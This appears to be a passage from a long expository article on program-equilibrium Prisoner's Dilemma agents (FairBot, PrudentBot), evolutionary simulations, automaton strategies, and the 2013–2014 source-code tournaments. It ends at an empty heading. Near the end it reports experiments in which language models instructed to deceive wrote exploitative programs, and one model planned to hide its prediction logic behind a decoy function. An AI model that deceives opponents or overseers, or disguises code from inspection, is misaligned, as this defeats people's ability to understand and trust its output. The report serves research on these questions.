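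None of these populations included PrudentBot, although Duclaux and colleagues worked out how it plays against each program. The library does contain three other programs that exploit CooperateBot: DefectBot, DBot and EBot. But none of them achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot(k) under the paper's main assumption, that no short enough certificate of a failed search exists. So they can profit only when CooperateBots are very common.

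Under that assumption, PrudentBot(k) would not change the final mixtures, because it would earn no more than DefectBot. If the certificates do fit, it would earn 3 from CooperateBots and 2 from FairBots, but 0 from TitForTatBots, which defect against any program that defects against CooperateBot. If c, f and t are the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and TitForTatBots, PrudentBot(k) would invade when 3c + 2f > 2, which simplifies to c > 2t. TitForTatBots therefore prevent the invasion as long as there is at least one of them for every two CooperateBots. Nobody has reported how many of the 955 mixed populations meet that condition.

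Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulations assuming that the certificates do fit. Populations then reached full cooperation in 95.9% of the runs, and the other 41 were still in full defection when the simulation ended. FairBot(k) starts from a weaker position because it now cooperates with DBot and EBot and earns 2 from each instead of 3. When all programs have equal shares of the population, its average payoff falls to 1.63, the same as TitForTatBot's.

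The paper's payoffs imply that some fully cooperative equilibria disappear under this second assumption, although the paper describes them as unchanged. For example, a population of two-thirds CooperateBots and one-third FairBots was an equilibrium before. DBot now exploits the CooperateBots and cooperates with the FairBots, as PrudentBot would, so it earns 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67 while everyone else earns 2. A population of only FairBots is still an equilibrium.

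### Programs hostile to one design

FairBot's success also depends on no other program targeting it. Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one. One troll defects only against the exact code of FairBot(k). This helps DefectBot, which earns 3 from the troll while FairBot(k) earns 0. The share of runs that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%, and 23 of the remaining 25 runs were still in full defection at the end.

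Full cooperation returned to 100% when the researchers also added CIMCIC, another proof-based cooperator, and a counterpart that reverses the two moves. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot(k) against all eight original programs, but the troll does not recognise its different code. Both survived in every run. A troll could easily target a single focal program if every designer submitted it, but compatible programs with different code are harder to single out.

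Populations also stop cooperating when programs have too little information about which program they are facing. In another experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only probabilities for its opponent's identity. A program cooperated if there was at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. When signals based on the opponent's behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about its identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. For programs that required certainty before cooperating, the signals had to remove all of the uncertainty.

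### The argument that drift ends in defection

A contributor to a forum discussion of FairBot and PrudentBot predicted a much worse outcome. Random mutations occasionally turn a FairBot into a CooperateBot, which earns as much as its neighbours, so selection doesn't remove it. Once enough CooperateBots accumulate, DefectBots can exploit them and spread, even though the remaining FairBots defect against the DefectBots. The contributor thought that PrudentBots would only delay this, because they fail to punish most kinds of exploitable programs and can themselves mutate into FairBots. CliqueBots would be more stable, because they defect against every mutant.

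The first step is sound for a population without defectors. In a population of N programs, the descendants of a single CooperateBot have a 2/N chance of growing by drift alone to half the population, the threshold at which DefectBots can invade. A larger population makes each lineage less likely to reach that threshold but also produces more mutants, and the two effects cancel. If a fraction u of FairBots turn into CooperateBots in each generation, a lineage will reach the threshold about once every 1/(2u) generations.

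But mutation also produces DefectBots, which the argument brings in only at the end. Each one that appears earlier costs CooperateBots more than FairBots, because it exploits only the CooperateBots. Suppose that programs turn into DefectBots r times as often as FairBots turn into CooperateBots, and that CooperateBots never turn back. In a population large enough to contain a few DefectBots at all times, the CooperateBots' share settles where mutation adds them as fast as the DefectBots remove them:

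> c = 1/(2 + r).

The share of CooperateBots always settles below the threshold of one half. If both mutations are equally common, CooperateBots settle at a third of the population. If the mutation to DefectBot is ten times rarer, they settle at 48%, and a small chance fluctuation could carry them over the threshold. The result does not apply if N is so small that DefectBots are usually absent, since CooperateBots can then drift freely.

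The last step of the argument, that populations stay in defection once they get there, holds only if programs are penalized for complexity. Without that penalty, a FairBot among DefectBots earns 1 from each of them, the same as they earn from each other, and 2 from any other FairBot, so FairBots can take over again. They spread slowly at first because their advantage is proportional to their share of the population, which explains why some of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated remained in full defection for so long.

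### How the assumptions change the result

Such assumptions are well known to matter in simulations of repeated games. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) lists the benefit-to-cost ratio, population size, intensity of selection and mutation rate among the parameters that affect the results. It adds that assuming extremely rare mutations is one way to reduce computing time. When mutations are that rare, each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single program.

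This simplification makes it possible to estimate how often a population of program players would be in mutual defection. The approximate figures below assume 1,000 programs, payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutants that are equally likely to be any of the other programs, and a chance of reproducing proportional to e raised to the payoff.

| Cost per level of depth | Time in defection without PrudentBot | Time in defection with PrudentBot |
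|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4% | 0.4% |
| **0.01** | 34% | 8% |
| **0.1** | 99.9% | 99.8% |

When programs aren't penalized for complexity, the population drifts from FairBots to CooperateBots and then to DefectBots, as the argument predicts. But a new FairBot has about a 1 in 40 chance of taking over a population of DefectBots, while a new CooperateBot has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over a population of FairBots. The population therefore spends most of its time cooperating, even without PrudentBots.

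A cost changes both of these chances. At ε = 0.1, CooperateBots take over from FairBots about 1 time in 10, and FairBots take over from DefectBots about 1 time in 12,000. PrudentBots barely help, because none are present when CooperateBots take over, and the next mutant is as likely to be a DefectBot as a PrudentBot. But under replicator dynamics, with the same four programs and cost, the population consists mostly of FairBots, because an infinite population never completely loses its PrudentBots.

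PrudentBot matters most at the intermediate cost of 0.01, where it reduces the time spent in defection from about a third to a twelfth. So, at least in this model, the drift argument is wrong that PrudentBot only causes a delay. But limited proof searches might remove this benefit.

### A simulation that could test this

No published simulation combines mutation, a finite population, a penalty for complexity and PrudentBot. A suitable test would start some populations with only FairBots and others with only DefectBots. It would vary the population size from about 100 to 100,000 and the mutation rate from one new program every few thousand generations to several per generation. It would run each combination with and without PrudentBot, and with complexity penalties of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. It would mainly measure the share of matches that end in mutual cooperation over a very long run, because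 a measurement at a single moment might fall between two collapses.

According to the drift argument, most populations end up defecting even when there is no penalty for complexity. If the estimates above are right, that happens only when the penalty is noticeable and the population is small enough to lose its PrudentBots. At a penalty of 0.1, increasing the population size and the mutation rate together should restore cooperation, because PrudentBots would then be present whenever CooperateBots began to spread.

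How programs mutate could matter as much as how often they do. All the models here pick mutants from a short list, whereas real mutations would edit code. An edit that breaks FairBot's proof search produces a program that always defects, because FairBot defects when it finds no proof. An edit has to remove the condition or change the default move to produce a CooperateBot, and there may be fewer ways to do that. Mutations to DefectBot would then be more common, which would keep CooperateBots rare. If they were five times as common as mutations to CooperateBot, CooperateBots would settle at about 14% of a large population. Random edits could also produce CliqueBots and programs that recognise CooperateBot by its text, and both would compete with PrudentBot without needing a theorem prover.

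## What repeated games show about simple reciprocators

FairBot's difficulty with unconditional cooperators has an older counterpart in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players meet many times and see each other's past moves but not each other's code. The strategy most like FairBot is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Even a tiny penalty for complexity makes always cooperating a better reply to tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself. Several strategies resist being replaced by unconditional cooperation in this way. They defect against unconditional cooperators, and at least one is no larger than tit-for-tat.

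### Strategies as machines with states

*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) represents a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move. After every round, the current state and the opponent's last move determine the next state. The number of states measures the strategy's complexity.

| Strategy | What it does | States |
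|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | Cooperates in every round | 1 |
| **Always-defect** | Defects in every round | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move | 2 |
| **Grim** | Cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever | 2 |
| **Three-round punisher** | Answers a defection with three defections, then cooperates again | 4 |

If the game never ends and each player's score is its average payoff per round, the payoffs from the opening rounds don't affect the score. Tit-for-tat then averages 2 against its own copy, 2 against always-cooperate and 1 against always-defect. FairBot gets the same payoffs in a single round against its own copy, CooperateBot and DefectBot.

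When tit-for-tat plays a copy of itself, neither program uses its defecting state. Suppose each state a program has lowers its score by 0.1 per round. Tit-for-tat then scores 1.8 against its copy, while always-cooperate scores 1.9 against tit-for-tat. But always-defect scores 2.9 against always-cooperate, and once everyone defects, tit-for-tat scores 0.8 while always-defect scores 0.9. The same chain of replies leads from FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot when modal depth is penalized.

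*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2014) models these three strategies in an infinite population with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When tit-for-tat carried a payoff penalty and there was no mutation, always-defect took over, whether the penalty was large or small. Adding a single kind of mutation, such as from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, could prevent this. For some combinations of penalty and mutation rate, the population cycled indefinitely from defection to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back. Any of the six possible one-way mutations between the strategies could produce such cycles.

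### What remains in equilibrium

Rubinstein studied players who want the machine with the highest average payoff and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest states. In his solution, neither player wants to replace their machine at any stage of the game. A player can therefore discard a state that will never be used again.

He proved that both players must then change their moves at the same time once play settles into a repeating cycle. The cycle therefore contains either only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or only rounds in which one player exploits the other, with the roles sometimes reversed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, he also ruled out any cycle that contains mutual cooperation, so the players either always defect or take turns exploiting each other. Taking turns evenly gives each player an average of 1.

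van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, a paper published in 2019, use an argument for games with discounting that helps explain why cooperation fails. Suppose two copies of a machine use all their states in a cycle that includes mutual cooperation. At some point in the cycle, the players' future payoffs are at their lowest. The round just before that point must be one of cooperation, because prospects improve after a round of mutual defection. A player who defects in that round gains immediately. The other machine can't respond with anything worse than the point it was about to reach anyway, so the defection goes unpunished.

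Cooperation becomes possible again if players choose their machines once and keep them. A machine can then use its punishing states at the start of the game, which gives the player a reason to include them despite the added complexity. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed this version and found that equilibrium payoffs still lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. Players therefore either mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection or take turns exploiting each other. They can always attain payoffs on the main diagonal, which includes mutual cooperation.

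With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and discounting, a machine of this kind needs at least two opening defections. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point, and one later round of mutual defection costs slightly less than 1 because it comes later. A suitable three-state machine defects twice, then cooperates as long as its opponent does, and starts again from the beginning after a defection. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, the normalised payoffs before complexity costs are:

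| Opponent of the three-state machine | Opponent earns | Machine earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own copy** | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 1.62 | 2.19 |

Always-cooperate has two fewer states but scores 0.19 less than a copy of the machine, so it cannot replace the machine if the penalty per state is less than 0.095. The machine's opening defections are worthwhile because they exploit always-cooperate, although only for two rounds.

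### Two definitions of stability with opposite results

Biologists ask whether a strategy can resist a small number of mutants. Let u(a, b) be what strategy a earns against strategy b. Strategy a is evolutionarily stable if every mutant b meets one of these conditions:

- u(a, a) > u(b, a), so that b does worse than a against the existing population.
- u(a, a) = u(b, a) and u(a, b) > u(b, b), so that b does equally well against the existing population but worse than a against other mutants.

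When states matter only as a tie-breaker, the result depends on when they are counted. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) counts states before comparing how the two strategies do against the mutant. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) uses a modified definition that counts them last, after both payoff comparisons.

A tit-for-tat mutant in a population of always-defect averages 1 against the population, as always-defect does. Volij's order compares the number of states next, so the mutant fails because of its extra state. Binmore and Samuelson's order instead compares payoffs against the mutant next. Tit-for-tat earns 2 and always-defect earns 1, so the mutant can invade. A population of tit-for-tat can be invaded under both orders, because always-cooperate ties with it in every payoff comparison and has fewer states.

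Volij proved that always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy by his definition. For any machine a with at least two states, there is a machine b that makes the same moves as a does against its own copy but ignores its opponent's moves. The two machines have the same number of states and earn the same against each other and themselves, so selection cannot keep b out. But b never punishes defection, so always-defect does at least as well against b as b does against itself, and it has fewer states.

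Binmore and Samuelson found that only "utilitarian" outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive under the modified definition. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a surviving machine must therefore cooperate with its copies in all but the opening rounds. Their example is a machine called TAT-FOR-TIT.

Binmore and Samuelson's definition also implies that every surviving machine in a population of a single type exploits unconditional cooperators, although the definition never mentions exploitation. If a machine with two or more states cooperated with always-cooperate in the long run, the two would tie against each other and against themselves, and always-cooperate would be favoured because it has fewer states. A survivor must therefore keep defecting against always-cooperate in at least some rounds. One-state machines cannot survive, because always-defect invades always-cooperate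 and tit-for-tat invades always-defect.

Which order is more realistic depends on how the penalty for an extra state compares with the chance of meeting a mutant. If the penalty is much larger, saving a state matters more than doing well against mutants, and if it is much smaller, the reverse is true. The same comparison arose with FairBot, which does better than CooperateBot when the frequency of permanent defectors exceeds FairBot's complexity penalty.

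A positive cost of complexity in every match does not by itself rule out cooperation. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, replaced Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaker with such a cost and obtained a wide range of outcomes. According to Volij, these include, at least approximately, any average payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. But they are only neutrally stable, meaning that a mutant may do as well as the existing strategy but not better.

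### How neutral mutants open the way for defectors

Neutral stability leaves a population open to what van Veelen and García call an indirect invasion. A harmless mutant spreads by chance, which allows a second mutant to profit. In the three-state example above, the first mutant plays the same opening but keeps cooperating after its opponent defects. It earns 1.81, like everyone else. Always-defect would earn only about 1.60 against the original machine, but 2.62 against this mutant.

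Every cooperative equilibrium that van Veelen and García found under positive complexity costs has this weakness, but always-defect does not, because any mutant must exceed some fixed share of the population before it can spread. This evidence alone would suggest that cooperation disappears whenever complexity costs are positive.

Their simulations of finite populations show a more gradual change. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and endless repetition, cooperation was already close to zero when each state reduced a machine's payoff by 0.1. As this penalty approached zero, cooperation rose towards the level in populations without a penalty, which was still below 100%. A very small penalty also makes it possible for a population to escape defection. A machine that always defects against its own copy but would reward cooperation loses almost nothing by having an extra state, so it can spread by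 chance. Cooperative mutants can then benefit from its presence.

Larger populations also cooperated less at a fixed cost, because chance has less effect in them and mutants rarely become numerous enough to displace always-defect.

### An exploiter no larger than tit-for-tat

In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund popularized another reciprocator, win-stay, lose-shift. It repeats its previous move if the opponent cooperated and changes its move if the opponent defected, so it keeps a move that earned a payoff of 3 or 2 and abandons one that earned 1 or 0. Like tit-for-tat, it needs two states, one for each move.

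Two players who begin by cooperating and never make a mistake would not notice any difference between the strategies. But suppose that the first player defects once by mistake and registers that it has done so. The following moves show the first player's move and then the opponent's:

| Round | Tit-for-tat against always-cooperate | Win-stay, lose-shift against always-cooperate | Two copies of tit-for-tat | Two copies of win-stay, lose-shift |
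|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (mistake)** | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| **2** | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, D |
| **3** | C, C | D, C | D, C | C, C |
| **4** | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C |

When win-stay, lose-shift defects by mistake against always-cooperate, it earns 3, so it keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. Against a copy of itself, the mistake leads to mutual defection in round 2, and then both players return to cooperation. Two copies of tit-for-tat instead take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake.

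If both players make mistakes rarely and at the same rate, win-stay, lose-shift defects against always-cooperate about half the time in the long run, earning about 2.5 per round while always-cooperate earns about 1. So a program that exploits others does not always need more states than one that doesn't.

However, win-stay, lose-shift uses more information than tit-for-tat, because it takes into account its own last move as well as the opponent's. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) classes it as a memory-one strategy and tit-for-tat as a reactive strategy, which responds only to the opponent's last move. A reactive strategy that cooperates reliably with its own copies has to answer cooperation with cooperation, so it must also cooperate with always-cooperate. Modal agents of rank 0 face a similar limit, because FairBot and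 CooperateBot both provably cooperate with them.

Tit-for-tat's next state depends only on the other player's last move, while the next state of win-stay, lose-shift also depends on its current state. Counting states misses this difference. Rubinstein, who used that measure, called it "very naive" and suggested that other measures might include the complexity of the rules for moving between states.

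Win-stay, lose-shift is also less safe than tit-for-tat. Against always-defect, it changes its move after every round, so it earns 0 and 1 in turn and averages 0.5. Always-defect averages 2, the same as win-stay, lose-shift earns against a copy of itself. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* reports that win-stay, lose-shift can maintain cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, which is exactly on that boundary.

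With Rubinstein's payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, always-defect averages only 1.5 per round against win-stay, lose-shift. If win-stay, lose-shift starts in its defecting state, it meets Binmore and Samuelson's modified definition of stability. Two copies that start this way defect once and cooperate from then on. Starting this way, it also exploits always-cooperate, even if neither player makes a mistake.

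If a machine with one cooperating state and one defecting state exploits always-cooperate, as win-stay, lose-shift does, and resists always-defect, as tit-for-tat does, it can never return to cooperation once it defects. To keep exploiting always-cooperate, it must stay in its defecting state when the opponent cooperates. To avoid being exploited by always-defect, it must also stay there when the opponent defects. This machine is grim, which exploits always-cooperate after a mistake but also ends up defecting forever against a copy of itself.

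Four states are enough to avoid this problem. The machine starts in a cooperating state and moves to a defecting state after its opponent defects or after its own mistake. It keeps defecting while the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, the machine cooperates for one round. It returns to its starting state if the opponent also cooperates in that round, and otherwise defects forever. This machine exploits always-cooperate after a mistake, returns to cooperation with a copy of itself, and loses only two rounds to always-defect. An opponent that times its defections can still exploit the round in which the machine offers cooperation. Exploitation alone therefore requires no additional states, but combining it with recovery and protection against always-defect does.

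### Which reciprocators evolution selects

Whether evolution favours an exploiter depends on the strategies available. Baek and colleagues simulated finite populations with rare mutations. Win-stay, lose-shift did best when players could use memory-one strategies and cooperating reduced their own payoff only slightly. When players were limited to reactive strategies, cooperation benefited from generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection.

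Generous tit-for-tat doesn't exploit always-cooperate, so without defectors, a population can drift from one to the other. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* found that more frequent mutation can prevent this. In populations of 100 players using reactive strategies, cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 1–3% per update. Mutation kept supplying defectors, which gave generous tit-for-tat a strict advantage over always-cooperate, and it also helped reciprocators invade populations of defectors. Selection therefore maintained a non-exploiting reciprocator without an exploiter like PrudentBot to remove unconditional cooperators.

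In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) extended this work to populations of up to 100,000. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, strategies with a memory of one round reached the maximum payoff in every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma he tested. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, many versions ended with low payoffs.

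He also studied a game in which cooperators gave up a payoff equal to 95% of the benefit they provided. Populations of 1,000 under strong selection spent nearly all their time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because reciprocators had drifted towards being too lenient. A diverse mix of strategies slowed this drift in large populations.

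The strategies that emerged were usually probabilistic. When Nowak allowed only nearly deterministic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, those that remembered one round were inefficient in most of the games, while those that remembered two reached the maximum payoff in all of them. In games where full cooperation is best, the successful two-round strategies could correct mistakes. The model did not reduce a strategy's payoff for using more memory.

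Larger populations cooperated more in Nowak's model but less in van Veelen and García's. The models differ in two important ways. Van Veelen and García reduced a strategy's payoff for each state it had, and the invasions they analysed begin with a single new mutant that must spread by chance or overcome a barrier. Nowak's populations received about ten new strategies per generation, so reciprocators often had each other to cooperate with. His result supports the expectation that large populations of programs with frequent mutation would keep cooperating, but nobody has shown that this remains true when complexity lowers payoffs.

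### What changes when players can read code

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, before it has any evidence about its opponent, so it loses that round to always-defect. The loss doesn't affect its average payoff in an endless game, but it would be the whole result in a one-shot game. FairBot avoids this loss by cooperating only if it first finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable even in a single game, not just on average.

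Exploiting unconditional cooperators also works differently in repeated games, where a player sees only past moves and has to defect to find out whether the opponent will tolerate it. Win-stay, lose-shift runs this test when it defects by mistake, and machines that open with a defection run it by design. The test can disrupt cooperation with a reciprocator. For instance, after one mistake, win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat repeat a three-round cycle in which each averages 1.33 per round instead of 2. PrudentBot doesn't have to defect to test its opponent, because it can check from the code how the opponent would treat DefectBot.

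Reading code also protects PrudentBot against some neutral mutants. The machine b in Volij's proof would never punish a defector, but it behaves exactly like the original whenever the two play each other, so the original can't detect the difference by observing b's moves. PrudentBot could detect the equivalent change in a program if the program now cooperated with DefectBot.

That check covers only one defector. Consider a program that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else. It passes PrudentBot's test and earns 2 in a population of PrudentBots, the same as everyone else. If programs aren't penalized for complexity, such programs can accumulate by drift, and a DefectBot with one added comment can then exploit them. A population of PrudentBots is protected against drift towards CooperateBot but remains open to indirect invasion through programs that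 compare text.

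## What people and language models submit when programs can read each other

Researchers chose which programs would meet in the equilibria and simulations discussed so far, but people who entered an open tournament in 2013 chose what to submit. Three submitted CooperateBot, nobody submitted a plain DefectBot, and most of the other programs cooperated with the CooperateBots instead of exploiting them. A second tournament and recent experiments with language models produced many conditional cooperators, but these had few chances to exploit unconditional cooperators.

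### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen ran the tournament on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). Every program played each of the others once, for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

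*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries. The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39 points in 20 matches, one fewer than each program would have earned if all had cooperated. Her program ignored its opponent's code and defected at random 80% of the time. The second- and third-place programs also ignored the code and flipped a coin.

With one match per pair, luck mattered a great deal. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter therefore reran the tournament 100 times, which changed the order:

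| Entry | First run | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with the CooperateBots and defected against everyone else |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every match of the first run |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated its opponent and tried to trick other simulators |
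| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.5 | Flipped a coin |
| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.0 | Flipped a coin |
| **nshepperd** | 25 | 26.6 | Used part of PrudentBot's rule, but often crashed |
| **Three CooperateBots** | 24–28 | 26.1 | Cooperated |

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, concludes from the three random winners that attempts to analyse the opponent's code had failed. The reruns suggest that only mutual cooperation between programs that simulated each other failed, because Quinn's program treated different opponents differently and still came first on average. selbram had expected to meet many simulators and cooperate with them, but ended up with something close to DefectBot.

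Random opponents caused some of the trouble, because a program may see such an opponent cooperate in simulation and then defect in the real match. Programming errors caused more. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other code, as was common among the entries.

No entrant described a program that searched for proofs. Ten seconds is very little time for an unguided search, and entrants would have had to write their own theorem prover in a language many of them barely knew. The tournament therefore did not test FairBot or PrudentBot as logicians define them.

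### How the entries treated CooperateBot

A CooperateBot earned 2 points from each opponent that cooperated and nothing from the rest, so half its score is the number that cooperated. In the first run, the three CooperateBots received cooperation from 10, 11 and 12 of the 18 other entries. The average over the reruns was 11. The remaining seven or so defected, crashed or ran out of time. Four of the 18 played at random, and roughly nine or ten of the other 14 cooperated.

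nshepperd had planned to include PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot to exploit "stupid bots like cooperatebot", but removed it because other programs might check how their opponents treated CooperateBot and defect against those that exploited it. nshepperd regretted removing the condition after learning that three CooperateBots had entered.

Some programs in the tournament checked how an opponent would play against a third program. The sample entry in the tournament rules cooperated only if its opponent would cooperate with a particular CooperateBot, and BloodyShrimp faced more programs with simple tests of this kind than expected. This is some evidence against Barasz and colleagues, who had doubted that anyone would meet such opponents, although entrants may have copied the idea from the sample.

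Quinn's program cooperated with the CooperateBots because Quinn hoped this would help it pass such tests, and a comparison with selbram's program suggests that this raised its score. Quinn's program gave up 3 points by cooperating with three CooperateBots. From the other 17 opponents, it earned about 31.1 points on average, and selbram's earned about 27.2. The difference of almost 4 points is what a defector gains if two more opponents cooperate with it. The two programs differed in other ways too, so cooperating with the CooperateBots may not explain the whole difference. Quinn's program also wasn't a fair player, since it defected against everything else.

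One entrant announced before the deadline that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperated with CooperateBot. But according to a later comment, the program they submitted defected against exactly those programs.

One person who submitted a CooperateBot had read the discussion beforehand and seen that people were more interested in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting anyone. They guessed that other programs would treat a CooperateBot well, while cleverer programs would fail to cooperate with each other. Another had simulated the proposed strategies in Python, where CooperateBot ranked fairly high, and did not know enough Scheme to write anything more complex. Most programs did cooperate with CooperateBot, but enough exploited it that all three CooperateBots finished near the bottom.

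The prize also affected what people wrote. It rewarded finishing first, so players had a reason to lower a rival's score even when they gained no points themselves. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents that simulated it twice would run out of time and earn 0 instead of 1. A player who cared only about their own points would have had no reason to add the wait.

### Simulation over a hundred rounds

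The next tournament, in 2014, made simulation easier. Its organiser, tetronian2, replaced Scheme with Haskell, reduced the penalty for running out of time and let programs run each other without reading the source code. Pairs now played 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program can simulate how its opponent will play a later round, which may require simulating an even later one. Because the game has a fixed length, this chain must stop at round 100.

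The organiser ran the eleven entries through 1,000 elimination tournaments. In 963 of them, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot cooperated throughout the final and tied for first place. DefectBot never got past the opening stage.

All three finalists looked for opponents that would not punish a defection, and defected if they found one. CheeseBot checked by simulation whether its opponent defected against DefectBot, much as PrudentBot does by proof. So programs that cooperate with each other and are ready to exploit an unconditional cooperator can win.

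That readiness may not have helped them, because no unconditional cooperator took part. DavidMonRoBot's author had expected the organiser's sample programs to play, and concluded afterwards that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well. The exploiting code even lost DavidMonRoBot points against another entry, SimpleTFTseer. DavidMonRoBot defected in the last round against opponents that did not simulate it. SimpleTFTseer predicted this from the first round and defected at once, so the two defected for practically the whole match and each earned about 100 points instead of 300.

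### Programs written by language models

Language models can write such programs without the coding difficulties that held back the 2013 entrants. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand other people's strategies. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a random string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict, as they had been for the 2013 simulators.

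This test measures whether a model can recognise a program that exploits unconditional cooperators. But an exploiter needs to recognise the unconditional cooperators, which requires predicting how a program responds to defection. The test's question cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from CooperateBot, because both cooperate for all ten rounds.

In the main experiment, copies of the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage, both copies saw the opponent's previous program and the full history of results. Each copy described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python function, and the two functions played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. While playing, each function could read the opponent's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing of three objectives ten times and used GPT-4o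 to classify how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one.

| Objective | Instruction | What GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff-maximising** | Maximise your score and defend it | A mixture of defence and exploitation |
| **Cooperative** | Maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deception, but defend it if necessary | Mostly defence, some imitation, little exploitation |
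| **Deceptive** | Maximise your score, and mislead the opponent if that helps | The most attempts at exploitation, and the only frequent feints |

The objective therefore changed what the models tried to do much more than it changed their payoffs. Deceptive programs did not substantially outperform their opponents, and cooperative programs lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. GPT-4o's classifications are better evidence of what the models intended than of what their programs achieved, because GPT-4o was also given each model's written plan, in which a deceptive model could state its intentions.

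The programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler from stage to stage. They read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. This trend may not reflect selection for a simple conditional cooperator, because nothing in the experiment penalised complexity, a program that can observe its opponent for ten rounds has little need to read the opponent's code, and tit-for-tat was very probably in the models' training data.

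In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the trend was the opposite, and programs grew more complex over most of the match. A player earned 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent lost 2 points if the coin was the opponent's colour. In one run, a deceptive model identified that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule and never reacted to the code it was shown. The model wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step and chose its own move accordingly. It planned to disguise the calculation with a decoy function, but the finished program has no decoy, and the prediction is plainly visible.

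This is a clear attempt to exploit a naive program, though the naive program was itself selfish. Nobody entered an unconditional cooperator in either game. Even the cooperative models were allowed to defend themselves, so their lower payoffs do not show how a CooperateBot would have fared. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate which objectives would spread in a population. In the coin game, the payoff-maximising type took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive models were both stable. Including an unconditional cooperator might have changed either result.

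A smaller experiment tested a looser version of CliqueBot. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, each wrote a program, without communicating, that was supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code resembled its own. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt also included advice to cooperate at the start and fall back on tit-for-tat, and programs that did this could produce the same figures without comparing code. Two programs by the same model are also more likely to resemble each other than two programs by unrelated authors.

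Other work of this kind does not settle the question. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had models revise programs in response to each other's code, but tested them on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task.

### Strategies written in ordinary language

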